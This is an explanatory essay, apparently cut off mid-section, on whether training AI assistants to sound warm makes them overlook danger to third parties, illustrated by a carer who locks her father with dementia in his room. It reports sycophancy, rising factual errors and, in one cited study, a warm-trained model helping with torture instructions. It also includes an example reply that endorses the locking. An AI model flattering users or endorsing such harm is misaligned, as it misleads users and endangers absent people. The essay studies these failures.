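# Does training AI assistants for warmth blunt their attention to danger to others?

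## What warmth training is and what noticing danger to others involves

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to reply to whatever a person types. The companies that build them shape the tone of the replies as well as the content, and many want the replies to sound friendly. Warmth training is any training that makes a model's replies sound friendlier, more caring or more empathetic. Millions of people now use warm-sounding models for advice, therapy and companionship, as the Oxford researchers Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher note in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026).

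People who ask for personal advice usually talk about somebody else, such as a partner, child, parent or colleague. That person, who is not in the conversation, is a third party. Sometimes the third party is at real risk of serious harm from the user, someone else or the circumstances. It is an open question whether warmth training makes an assistant more likely to comfort the user and less likely to notice, name or act on that danger. Most of the research addresses this question only indirectly, because studies of warmth training have measured factual errors and refusals, while studies of harm to third parties have rarely varied warmth.

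In an invented example, a woman writes to an assistant, "I lock my dad in his room when I go to work. He has dementia and I can't pay anyone to sit with him. I'm so tired. Please just tell me I'm not a bad daughter." She is asking for comfort, but she has also described a danger to her father. He could not leave the room in a fire, and if he fell, nobody would find him for hours. The assistant can reply warmly or coldly, and it can notice the danger or miss it, so there are four possible combinations.

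| | Alert to the danger | Blind to the danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Warm** | "You're not a bad daughter, and you sound exhausted. The locked door does worry me. If there were a fire, or he fell, he couldn't get out. How long is he alone, and could anyone look in on him tomorrow?" | "You're not a bad daughter. You're doing an impossible job with so much love, and you've found a way to keep him safe while you work. Be gentle with yourself tonight." |
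| **Cold** | "Do not lock a person with dementia in a room alone. He cannot escape a fire or get help after a fall. Arrange supervision before your next shift." | "Whether someone is a bad daughter is a matter of opinion. Fatigue is common among carers who work. A weekly schedule may help." |

All four replies are easy to write, so a reply can be both kind and alert to danger. A cold reply can also overlook the father. It is still uncertain whether training a model to be warmer also tends to make it less attentive to danger to others.

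### Warmth and its neighbours

Ibrahim and colleagues define a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent, by signalling trustworthiness, friendliness and sociability. They take the idea from the stereotype content model, a theory in social psychology that treats warmth as one of the basic dimensions on which people judge each other. People judge warmth by asking whether someone means to help or harm them. Warmth in this sense is the user's impression. The daughter may well infer good intent from the warm, blind reply. Her father might infer something else if he could read it, but the definition doesn't include his impression.

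The way researchers measure warmth has the same limit. Ibrahim and colleagues used a score that compares how probable a text is after an opening such as "My friend said" with how probable it is after "The stranger said". The other warm openings name a lover, a mentor and an idol, and the other cold ones name an enemy, an examiner and a dictator. People who rated the models' outputs agreed that the fine-tuned models seemed warmer, so the score tracks something real. But it responds only to wording. A reply that asks how many hours the father spends alone and who else has a key may sound a little more like the examiner than the friend, however much it helps him.

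Empathy is a broader concept, which psychologists commonly divide into three parts: understanding what another person feels, sharing the feeling, and caring about the person. A reply to the daughter can show understanding by recognizing the guilt beneath her tiredness. It can also express shared feeling and care, though whether a language model has either is a separate question. Empathy can extend to more than one person. Someone who fully understood her message would think of her worrying at work, and also of an old man trying a door that won't open. Both warm replies in the table express empathy for the daughter, but only the alert one also expresses empathy for him.

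Rapport is the ease and trust that build up between two parties over a conversation. A single reply can help or hurt it. If the daughter has been writing to the same assistant every night for a month, a sentence about the locked door risks some of the rapport they have built, but that rapport might also lead her to take the sentence seriously.

The most important distinction here is between validation and endorsement, because they sound alike. Validation tells users that their feelings are understandable, such as this woman's exhaustion and her wish to hear that she is not failing him. Endorsement tells users that their actions or beliefs are right. A reply can validate without endorsing, as the table shows. Both warm replies open by telling her that she is not a bad daughter, which reassures her about her character but leaves open whether she should lock the door. The blind reply then endorses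 the locking by saying that she has "found a way to keep him safe". The distinction is less clear in practice, because a tired reader who has just confessed to something may take "you're not a bad daughter" as permission unless another sentence tells her otherwise.

The distinction between validation and endorsement matters for warmth training. Ibrahim and colleagues made their models warmer by increasing their use of empathetic expressions, inclusive pronouns such as "we", informal language and validating language. They did not train the models to endorse what users say, and only a test can show whether a model that learns to validate also starts to endorse.

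### How developers make a model warm

One method is supervised fine-tuning, in which a finished model is trained further on example replies that it learns to imitate. The developer collects real conversations, has a person or another model rewrite each reply in a warmer style, and trains on the rewritten versions. In the Oxford experiment, which found that the warmer models made more factual errors, the researchers instructed the rewriting model to preserve the exact meaning, content and accuracy of each original. A faithful rewrite of the cold, alert reply to the daughter's message would add warmth and still mention the fire and the fall, so no single example would teach the model to leave the danger out. The worry is about what the model learns from the warm style as a whole. Ibrahim and colleagues reasoned that in the human writing from which models first learn, warm phrasing tends to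 appear alongside accommodating behaviour, such as softening hard truths and avoiding contradiction, so training a model to write more warmly might also make it more accommodating.

In preference training, people, or a model standing in for them, compare replies, and the training rewards the kind they rate higher. If raters like warm replies, the model becomes warmer, even if nobody explicitly asks for warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that raters may implicitly reward warmth over correctness, and so teach a model to favour harmony with the user when it conflicts with honesty. Something similar happened in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model, increased its sycophancy, meaning its tendency to agree with or flatter users beyond what the evidence warrants. According to *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of models against their makers' published rules, OpenAI attributed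 this to poor weighting of feedback signals. The carer's case shows a weakness of ratings, because the daughter, who asked for comfort, can rate the reply but her father can't.

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. This isn't training, but it can produce much the same voice. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a system prompt update in January 2026 that made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational and better at adapting its tone to the context. The same entry mentions that users can adjust characteristics such as warmth and emoji use in their settings. A daughter who had turned the warmth up months earlier, for pleasant chat about recipes, would presumably get the same voice on the night she wrote about the door. Ibrahim and colleagues also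 tested system prompts and found that accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than with fine-tuning.

Commercial assistants may combine all of these methods, and companies disclose little about the mix. When one gives a warm reply that overlooks danger to others, it is therefore hard to tell which method produced the reply or whether warmth contributed to the oversight. This is one reason controlled experiments, which change a model's warmth and hold the rest constant, are stronger evidence here than anecdotes.

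### Four steps from message to response

"Noticing danger" covers several tasks, including detecting the danger, naming it, weighing it against the user's comfort, and acting on it. A model can fail at any one of them.

The model first has to detect the danger, which is harder than it looks in the daughter's message. She writes mostly about her own guilt and mentions a lock, an illness and a job, but not fire, falls, thirst or panic. From those three facts, the model has to infer a danger that she has not recognised, or has not written down. It also has little evidence, since she does not say how long her shift is or whether a neighbour has a key. How well a model distinguishes dangerous messages from harmless ones is a separate question from how much evidence it needs before it warns the user.

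Naming the danger, or risk acknowledgement, means stating it in the reply in words the user cannot miss. It is the easiest of the four steps to measure because researchers can check for it by reading the text. A model can detect a danger without naming it. OpenAI (2025) explains in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, that some of its models reason through a problem in hidden text before they answer. That text could contain the sentence "the father is at risk if there is a fire" while the reply offers only sympathy. The daughter sees only the reply, so she would be no better informed than if the model had missed the danger.

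The weight a reply gives to the danger depends on where it mentions the danger and how forcefully. If the assistant spends four paragraphs telling the carer how loving she is and closes with "and do make sure he's comfortable in there!", it has mentioned her father's situation but given it almost no weight. A reply can also give her too little comfort. Comforting her matters in itself, and it can help her father too, because a carer who feels accused may leave the chat and go on locking the door. A good reply is kind enough to keep her reading and still makes the warning clear.

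For an assistant in an ordinary chat, acting mostly means choosing what to say next. It can ask how long he is alone and whether anyone could reach him. It can give advice, for instance to ask a relative or neighbour to help tomorrow and to call his doctor or the local social services about day care. It can also decline a specific request. If the daughter next asked which bolt an old man could not force, the assistant could refuse to answer that and keep talking about the rest. A reply that says "that worries me" and then moves on to breathing exercises detects and names the danger but does not act on it.

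Warmth training might interfere at any of these points, and the remedy would depend on which one. Training would have to improve the model's grasp of what messages imply if it misses the danger, but change its incentives if it detects the danger and stays silent. More knowledge about dementia would not help in the second case. Tests of factual accuracy, which make up most of the evidence on warmth training, do not distinguish these failures in a case like the father's. Tests of refusal do not either, because the daughter has not asked for anything a model would normally refuse.

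### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they want

Company documents describe how developers want a model to behave, so they aren't evidence of how it does behave. They do show whether the instructions give any weight to the father's interests.

In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". The current edition, announced on 29 October 2026 in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It removed most of the detailed guidance on style. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises care as paying attention to the situation of "those affected", following the norms of society and the relevant profession, and producing dependable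 work. "Those affected" is a broader group than "users", and on any natural reading it includes a man behind a locked door. On the same day, OpenAI adjusted GPT-6 for its free users to reduce overly flattering language, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

One of OpenAI's broader goals, listed in *Our approach to the Model Spec* from March 2026, is to "prevent our models from causing serious harm to users or others". The daughter was already locking the door before she wrote, so the assistant would not cause a fire or a fall, though it might make it easier for her to keep locking the door. A rule against causing harm applies more clearly to an assistant that endorses the lock than to one that says nothing about it.

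The October 2026 text also addresses requests for comfort. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage which warns that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails its users where they most need it, and that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines their agency. The text recommends raising overlooked consequences and leaving the decision to the user. That is sensible advice where users bear the consequences of their own choices. In the daughter's case her father bears them, so the model must also rely on the values of care and harm minimisation. Mowshowitz complains that many of the document's new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance for hard cases, and this is a hard case. He also regrets the removal of "kindness" and "love humanity", which he regards as more than a change of style.

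The closest thing to a rule on validation dates from the October 2025 edition. According to the OpenAI release notes, the model should acknowledge feelings "without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas". This is nearly the same as validation without endorsement, but OpenAI wrote it for users who show signs of self-harm, delusion or mania, where the person in danger is the user.

Anthropic has said it wants Claude to maintain a "warm relationship" with users, as Ibrahim and colleagues report. Its constitution, a long statement of how Claude should act and why, also addresses flattery. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Amanda Askell of Anthropic says it is acceptable to say something hard to hear, so long as it is not harsh or mean, and calls this "a way of exemplifying care for the person". On that view, the warm, alert reply is the warmer of the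 two, because it treats the daughter as someone who can bear the truth. But Askell is describing care for the listener, and a model could show the daughter this care over her own health and still overlook her father.

### Three explanations

If a warmth-trained assistant sends the daughter a warm reply that misses the danger to someone else, there are three possible explanations. The first is that warmth itself is to blame, because the habits of speech that make a reply sound caring also make the model less likely to contradict or alarm the user. The second is that developers train for warmth with examples and rewards that seldom require the model to be kind and firm in the same reply, though it could learn to be both. The third is that the model has learned to take the user's side, so it considers only the daughter's account and needs, whether its tone is warm or cold.

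## The case that warmth itself dulls attention to others

Suppose the daughter's assistant sends her a warm reply that leaves out the locked door. On the view that warmth itself is to blame, the developer need not have made any mistake, because a model that learns to sound caring also learns to spare the user bad news. At its strongest, the argument has four premises:

1. In human writing, warmth tends to go with avoiding contradiction.
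2. A model that trains on warm text learns the avoidance along with the tone.
3. A model that softens or drops unwelcome facts in general will do the same with unwelcome facts about a victim, such as the father behind the door.
4. Sympathy for one person narrows concern for others, so a reply full of feeling for the daughter has less room for him.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Psychologists have studied tact and sympathy in people for decades, and researchers have tested whether warmth training makes models less accurate. Almost nobody has tested whether any loss of accuracy extends to facts about someone in danger, though the argument depends most on that step.

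### Tact, and how a model might pick it up

Research on human conversation gives the argument some initial support. Ibrahim and colleagues draw on studies of politeness and white lies, in which people soften difficult truths and avoid being direct to protect a relationship. They add that honesty is harder when the listener is a struggling friend or a powerful boss. The daughter is much like the struggling friend, and most people who have sat with an exhausted carer will have been tempted to say only that she is doing wonderfully.

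Yet warm people also give warnings, often without being asked. They say "text me when you get home", "have you shown anyone that mole?", or "you can't leave him on his own like that". Much affectionate writing expresses worry. The argument therefore depends on a narrower claim that comfort and correction seldom appear together in text resembling the training examples. Ibrahim and colleagues proposed this as a hypothesis and tested its implications, but did not count how often the two appear together in human writing.

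Fine-tuning a model for warmth may change more than its wording. The model already associates warm wording with a certain kind of speaker, and training may make it resemble that speaker in other ways, including the habit of not contradicting people. Ibrahim and colleagues point to similar spillovers in other work, where fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice caused broad changes in behaviour that the training examples did not contain.

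In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found a related link between emotion and sycophancy in a model without any extra warmth training. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and recorded the internal activity that went with each emotion. Artificially strengthening or weakening these patterns in other conversations changed how often Claude behaved sycophantically. According to *The Geometry of Yes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the patterns linked to sycophancy were those for loving, happy and calm, and suppressing positive emotions made the model less sycophantic but harsher.

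This supports the idea that care and agreement are connected inside a model, but another of the Anthropic tests limits what we can conclude from it. The researchers sent Claude eight messages whose mood differed from the one expected in the reply, and the "loving" pattern rose just before the reply in every case. One user, who had been awake for more than 24 hours, planned to drive through the night to save on a hotel, which would endanger other people on the road as well as the driver. Claude's reply began by saying that the plan was risky and that the dangers outweighed the saving. The researchers recorded only the first twenty or so word fragments, so it is unclear whether Claude went on to mention other drivers. Still, the "loving" pattern did not prevent a warning when the danger was the main subject of the message.

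### The Oxford experiment

The best evidence that warmth training leads to avoidance comes from an Oxford experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, which measured factual errors and refusals but not attention to third parties. They fine-tuned five models: Meta's Llama-8b and Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and OpenAI's GPT-4o. All five date from 2024, so the results may not describe the assistants people use now.

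The training material came from ShareGPT, a collection of about 100,000 conversations donated by ChatGPT users. The researchers sorted these into six types (refusals, factual questions, creative requests, technical requests, advice and everything else) and drew equally from each, for a total of 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style. They instructed it to write like "someone's closest and most supportive friend", to validate feelings, and to offer "sincere reassurance and encouragement", while keeping every fact. These instructions appear in an earlier public version of the study, the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). The models' warmth scores rose steeply during the first two passes through the material and then levelled off, so the researchers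 compared each original model with its version after two passes.

Some of these instructions go beyond tone. Reassuring the daughter partly means suggesting that things are all right, and whether they are depends on what happens behind the door. A closest friend also takes your side. If a model trained this way overlooked the father, it would be hard to tell whether the warm phrasing, the reassurance or the loyalty was responsible.

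The original and warm models then answered four sets of questions with known answers. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. Disinfo, part of the MASK benchmark, tests whether a model will promote conspiracy theories and other false stories. MedQA comes from medical exams. The researchers used 500 questions from each set except Disinfo, which has only 125. GPT-4o marked the answers. In a sample, its marks matched one human marker's 90 per cent of the time and another's 86 per cent.

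The original models got 4 to 35 per cent of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average rise across models and tasks was 7.43 points. Relative to each task's starting level, errors rose by about 60 per cent on average.

Some of the errors could hurt somebody. In a summary of the study, Ibrahim and colleagues describe asking whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models call the idea a hoax, but a warmer one might answer that it is fascinating how coughing "can sometimes provide relief". A user could ask that question while someone else was having a heart attack.

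### Sad users and false beliefs

The researchers next added a sentence or two to the same questions. In some versions, the user expressed happiness, anger or sadness. In others, the user sounded close to the model, looked up to it or gave it orders. Still others mentioned that the stakes were high or low. The user sometimes also stated a wrong answer, such as "I told them I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. The analysis covered almost 440,000 answers.

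Sadness widened the gap in error rates between warm and original models the most, from 7.43 to 11.9 percentage points. Happiness and anger did not change the gap significantly, and it shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. When the user stated a false belief, warm models' error rates were 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion. The daughter's message is sad throughout, so these results suggest that a warm model may be more likely to overlook the danger to her father.

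However, the averages hide large differences between models. The table uses figures from the 2025 preprint to show how many percentage points each model's error rate rose after warmth training.

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | Sad user with a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b | 0.3 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70b | 4.8 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32b | 9.7 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
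| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.9 |

Warmth training barely reduced Llama-8b's accuracy unless the user was sad, as the argument predicts. With Mistral-Small and GPT-4o, sadness on its own narrowed the accuracy gap between the warm and original models. If warm models generally shielded sad people from the truth, the effect should appear in all five models, but it appears in only three.

Most of the 11-point figure for false beliefs has little to do with agreement. In the preprint's analysis, warm models made about 7.6 points more errors than the originals even when the user stated no belief, and a false belief added roughly 3.4 points to that. Those 3.4 points are good evidence of sycophancy, but reluctance to contradict cannot explain the other 7.6, because those users had offered no opinion to contradict. The cause of those errors must be broader than tact, and *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for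 Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) attributes them to the fine-tuning data, not the warmth.

### Where "10 to 30 points" comes from

The published paper's abstract gives the rise in errors as 10 to 30 percentage points. This range is higher than the average of 7.43 because it describes particular models under particular conditions. In the preprint's breakdown by model and type of message, most of the gaps of 10 points or more are from Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b. The largest is 27.5 points, for Qwen-32b with sad users who held a false belief. GPT-4o mostly lost between 2 and 8 points. Each figure in the breakdown is an average over the four question sets, so the gap on a single set could be wider.

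The university's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), added to the confusion by reporting "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", because per cent and percentage points measure different things. If a model goes from 10 errors in a hundred answers to 17, its error rate has risen by 7 points, but it makes 70 per cent more mistakes. For an ordinary question to an ordinary warm model, a rise of about 7 points is the better guide. The press release's range is closer to a worst case, in which a distressed user is wrong about something, though this happens every day.

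### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of the style of the examples, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks, starting with general ability. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The exception was Llama-8b, which fell from 63.8 to 55.2 per cent on MMLU. For the other four models, the extra errors in conversation do not come from a general loss of knowledge.

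Reply length was another possible cause. Warm replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the originals, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. After the researchers adjusted for length, warmth training still added 6.99 points to the error rate. Length could matter more for danger than for trivia, because a trivia reply needs only a few words to give the answer it must include, while a reply that comforted the daughter would seem complete without a warning. The 143 characters that the warm replies lost on average would be enough for a sentence about fires and falls.

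As the strongest check, the researchers trained "cold" versions of Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models ranged from 3 points worse than the originals to 13 points better. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79 per cent of the conditions. This shows that fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't have to reduce accuracy. It is weaker evidence that warmth reduces it, because the two styles may differ in other ways, as Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge. In their instructions for the cold version, they asked for information delivered "efficiently and clearly", and practice at that could easily help a model answer quiz questions.

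Finally, they gave three of the original models a system prompt asking for the same warm style. If warmth itself did the harm, prompting for it should do harm too. The preprint reports details for two of the models. Qwen-32b lost about 4 points of accuracy on plain questions and 9 when the user stated a false belief. Llama-70b became about 4 points more accurate on plain questions. Its accuracy fell mainly when users were both upset and wrong, and then by less than 4 points. Llama-70b's gain is difficult to reconcile with the idea that warmth always reduces accuracy, although its losses with upset users who held false beliefs still fit the argument.

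### From unwelcome facts to a person in danger

The father's situation is unwelcome news, much like being wrong about history. It spoils the comfort the daughter asked for, and she is in the mood in which three of the five warm models did worst. Ibrahim and colleagues also briefly mention early evidence that, in personal-advice scenarios, their warm models more often affirmed users when they should not have. This may be the most relevant result in the paper, because personal advice usually involves somebody else, but it concerns endorsement of the user and not whether the replies named a danger to anyone.

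None of the four question sets tested whether a model would notice danger to a third party. MedQA does include third parties, because the researchers reworded its exam questions to sound like conversation, changing "a 15-year-old boy" to "my brother, a 15-year-old". Errors rose more on these questions than on the other three sets, so warmth training did make models worse at answering questions about sick relatives. The preprint reproduces one warm reply from Llama-70b to a question about the side effects of a husband's heart drug. The reply first acknowledges how heavy a load the user must be carrying, then turns to the side effects. That order hints that warmth draws attention toward the user, but the user had asked about the drug directly, so the model didn't have to notice a danger on its own. The researchers also didn't test a version in which the user was the patient, so the results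 don't show whether warm models answer worse about relatives than about users.

The marking was also too lenient to detect the subtler failures that matter here. GPT-4o was told to accept an answer if any part of it agreed with the correct one. That rule is fair for a quiz, but applied to the daughter's message, it would accept a reply that buried the warning at the end.

#### Why the refusal results count against the argument

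Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether warmth training made models more willing to help with openly harmful requests. They counted how often each model refused such requests from the AdvBench benchmark. GPT-4o refused 98.7 per cent before warmth training and 98.5 per cent after it. Llama-70b went from 95.4 to 93.5 per cent, Qwen-32b from 99.0 to 98.7, and Llama-8b from 97.9 to 98.3. Mistral-Small refused about half both before and after. None of these changes is larger than the margin of error.

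This is a problem for the argument. A flat refusal disappoints a user more than almost anything else an assistant can say, and it often protects someone else. If warmth training made models reluctant to displease people in general, refusals should have become rarer. Instead, the warm models gave way to users on facts but still refused harmful requests. Anyone who thinks they would overlook the danger to the father has to explain why they would treat it like a fact about history rather than a request for a bomb recipe.

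A model trained for warmth could refuse every request in AdvBench and still send the daughter a reply that misses the danger to the father. The researchers deliberately kept refusals in the training material as one of six equally sampled types, so the models saw many examples of how to say no warmly. The sampling did not guarantee any examples of a warm reply that raises a danger the user had not asked about. Harmful requests are also easier to recognise, because the harm is in the request itself, whereas the model has to infer the danger to the father. It then has to raise that danger unprompted, whereas a refusal only requires it to decline.

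The preprint also contains a hint that warmth training made some models refuse less often. On the medical questions, Llama-70b declined to answer 633 times before warmth training and 50 times after, and Llama-8b went from 708 to 56. The cold version of Llama-70b declined 710 times, so in that model the drop came with the warm style and not with fine-tuning itself. The other three models changed little or declined more often. The researchers identified refusals by phrases such as "I cannot" and left them out of their error counts. Although declining to diagnose someone's brother can be mere fussiness and is not the same as warning that he is in danger, it is a form of caution about a third party, and warmth training removed most of it in the two Llama models.

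#### A second test with a different result

A more recent paper, *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026), casts some doubt on the AdvBench result. Cheung and Yang trained four small models for warmth, using the Oxford rewriting procedure on conversations from the same source. They then sent each model 300 harmful instructions in ten categories. Warmth training raised the compliance rate above the original model's in two of the four. On a separate set of 265 hostile prompts, which included tricks for getting round a refusal, it raised the rate of harmful replies in one model.

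In another experiment, Cheung and Yang trained the models on existing collections of sympathetic conversation instead of rewritten replies. After training on EmpatheticDialogues, compliance rose from 40 to 75 per cent in a Qwen model and from 60 to 88 per cent in a Mistral model. ESConv, a collection of emotional-support conversations, raised compliance in two models and lowered it in the other two. If sympathy alone weakened refusals, both collections should have weakened them. Cheung and Yang attribute the weaker refusals to warmth and compliance occurring together in such data, not to empathy itself.

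In one of their examples, a user asks for step-by-step instructions for torturing another person, who is not in the conversation. The model with ordinary warmth training suggests methods and tells the user twice that it is there "every step of the way". The reply shows no concern for the victim.

Differences in method may explain the disagreement with the Oxford result. Cheung and Yang used models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), while the largest Oxford model had far more. Cheung and Yang also set the learning rate, which controls how far each example shifts the model, twenty times higher than the Oxford team did for its open models. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", so they may have missed refusals that a warm model worded differently. Their study shows that heavy-handed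 warmth training can weaken refusals in small models. Every prompt was an attempt to get harmful help, so the study does not show what happens when users mention a danger in passing.

### Sympathy for one child

The claim that sympathy for one person narrows concern for others is based on research on people. The standard evidence comes from the social psychologist Daniel Batson, who studied empathic concern. His essay for the National Humanities Center, *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), defines it as an "other-oriented emotion felt for someone in need", such as sympathy, compassion or tenderness. Batson is best known for arguing that this emotion makes people want to help, not just to feel better themselves, but he also found that it can make them unfair.

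*Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Batson and colleagues, 1995) reports two experiments in which participants made decisions that affected the welfare of several other people. In the better known one, participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness. The researchers asked some participants to listen objectively and others to imagine how Sheri felt. Participants learned that a charity could pay for a drug that would make the rest of her life more comfortable, but that she was on a waiting list behind children who were in greater need or had waited longer. All participants could then move her into the group that would get help immediately, at the expense of the children above her. They did not know that Sheri and the charity were fictitious. About a third of those who had listened objectively moved her up, compared with about three-quarters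 of those who had imagined her feelings.

Participants knew about the other children because the researchers had told them. In the companion experiment, people who favoured the person they felt for still agreed that favouritism was less fair and less moral. So participants were aware of the others, but sympathy changed how much the others counted in their choices. Of the steps from message to response, Batson's results concern weighing and acting, not detection. An assistant that behaved the same way would register the father's danger but give it too little space compared with his daughter's exhaustion.

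The psychologist Paul Bloom used findings like these in a general case against relying on empathy, most fully in his book *Against Empathy* (2016). He compares empathy to a spotlight, which picks out the person in front of us and leaves everyone else in the dark. We feel it more strongly for one suffering child than for a thousand, and more readily for people who are attractive or similar to us. Sheri Summers is one of his examples. Instead of feeling what another person feels, Bloom recommends a more detached compassion, in which we wish people well and use reasoning to decide who needs help most. In the carer's case, the spotlight falls on the daughter because she is the one writing. Her message mentions her father only in two short sentences, about a lock and a diagnosis, and doesn't describe what the day is like for him.

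The emotion Batson studied is closer to the one Bloom recommends, which is a problem for Bloom's use of the experiment. Sympathy, compassion and tenderness are forms of concern that people can feel for Sheri without sharing her suffering. If these feelings led people to move her up the queue, then compassion can be partial too, and Bloom's alternative would have to rely mostly on its reasoning to prevent favouritism. This widens the worry about warm assistants, because their replies are full of expressions of care, and on this evidence care can favour one person without being empathy in Bloom's sense.

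Batson's later work suggests, more hopefully, that sympathy for one person can also spread to others. In *Empathy and Attitudes*, Batson, Polycarpou and colleagues (1997) led participants to feel empathy for a young woman with AIDS or for a homeless man. Their attitudes to people with AIDS, or to homeless people, then became more positive. A third experiment did the same with a convicted murderer, and attitudes to murderers improved too, most clearly when the researchers asked again a week or two later. Actions can change with attitudes. The National Humanities Center essay describes a peace workshop whose participants later gave more of their questionnaire payment to poor children from the other group than non-participants did.

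So concern can widen, but in these experiments it spread from one person to others of the same kind, and that would not obviously help the father. Sympathy for a tired carer might spread to tired carers everywhere while the people in their care remained in the background. The murderer is an uncomfortable example, since people can come to think better of killers as a group without giving any more thought to the victims. For the father to benefit, somebody has to imagine his position. Nobody asked participants in the 1995 experiment to imagine the feelings of the children ahead of Sheri, and the participants might have chosen differently if somebody had.

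### What carries over to a model

A language model that writes "you sound exhausted" may not feel anything, so Batson's findings do not apply to it directly. They could still matter through its training text. If people who write tenderly to one person tend to leave others out, a model that imitates their writing may do the same, even without the emotion that caused the omission. Ibrahim and colleagues proposed the same kind of inheritance for tact. Here it is only a conjecture, because no one has measured how often sympathetic writing omits third parties.

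Some causes of narrow sympathy in people have no obvious counterpart in an assistant. A person can get so caught up in one individual's distress that they have little attention left for anyone else. A model processes every word of the daughter's message, including the ones about the lock. Batson's participants also had to choose between children, since Sheri could move up only if others waited longer. The assistant doesn't have to choose between people in this way. It can comfort the daughter in one sentence and ask about the fire risk in the next, and she loses only a moment of undisturbed relief.

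The Anthropic research suggests another difference between people and models. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion patterns in Claude mostly reflect the emotional content of the words being processed at that moment. The patterns alone do not keep a lasting record of how any one person feels, though the model can work that out from earlier words. A person who has spent an hour feeling for Sheri carries that feeling into the decision, but a model's pattern for love may not stay fixed on one person. It might attach to the father as soon as the reply turned to him, which would make it more important whether the reply mentions him at all. This is speculation from research on a single model, and the researchers did not test messages about third parties in danger.

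Batson's experiment does suggest a caution for testing warm models. His participants could have passed any test of whether they knew about the other children, and only their decisions revealed the effect of sympathy. A warm model could likewise answer correctly when asked "is anyone in this message at risk?" and still neglect the people at risk when it replies to the message.

### The missing experiment

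No published study appears to have trained a model for warmth and then measured whether it notices, mentions or acts on danger to a third party. The claim that warmth itself dulls attention to others has therefore not been directly tested.

Two studies from 2026 address this question indirectly. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), researchers trained three models to speak as a person would and gave them 40 messages from users in distress. Two of the models then suggested seeking help less often than before, by 33 and 23 percentage points. The third showed a drop of 10 points, which could have been chance. The effect came from speaking as a person, regardless of the beliefs the training conveyed. The Oxford rewrites were meant to have the voice of a close friend, so that kind of warmth training might have a similar effect. However,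 the people who needed help in this study were the users themselves, not others.

In the other study, *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), researchers trained a model on documents that described AI assistants as compassionate towards animals. The model became noticeably more compassionate towards them, so developers can evidently train concern directly for those who take no part in the conversation. But the effect did not hold up well under later fine-tuning, and the study did not vary how warmly the model spoke to its users.

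Researchers could build a direct test fairly easily from existing materials. They could write pairs of messages like the daughter's, identical except that in one a neighbour sits with the father all day. They could send both to an original model, a warm one, a cold one and one fine-tuned on the same conversations with no change of style, then count how often each model's replies named the danger and rate how prominently they did so. Comparing replies within each pair would show whether a model that warned more often was better at telling danger from safety or just more likely to warn in both cases.

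Such a test could also distinguish between the two ways warmth might do harm. If the problem is tact, a warm model would stay silent mainly about dangers that reflect badly on the user, such as the locked door, but would readily mention a faulty heater in the father's room, which is nobody's fault. If the problem is that sympathy for the daughter draws the model's attention away from her father, it would overlook the heater too.

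## The case that warmth and firm judgement can be trained together

If the daughter's assistant overlooks her father, the cause may be that its training gave it too little practice at being kind and firm together, rather than the warmth itself. Two studies from autumn 2026 provide most of the evidence. Shi and colleagues varied the warmth of the training and measured knowledge, honesty and harmful replies. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, varied the system prompt and measured whether models gave in to users and whether they acknowledged users' feelings. Neither team tested whether a model notices danger to a third party, so their results are only indirect evidence about the father's case.

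### The same conversations without the warmth

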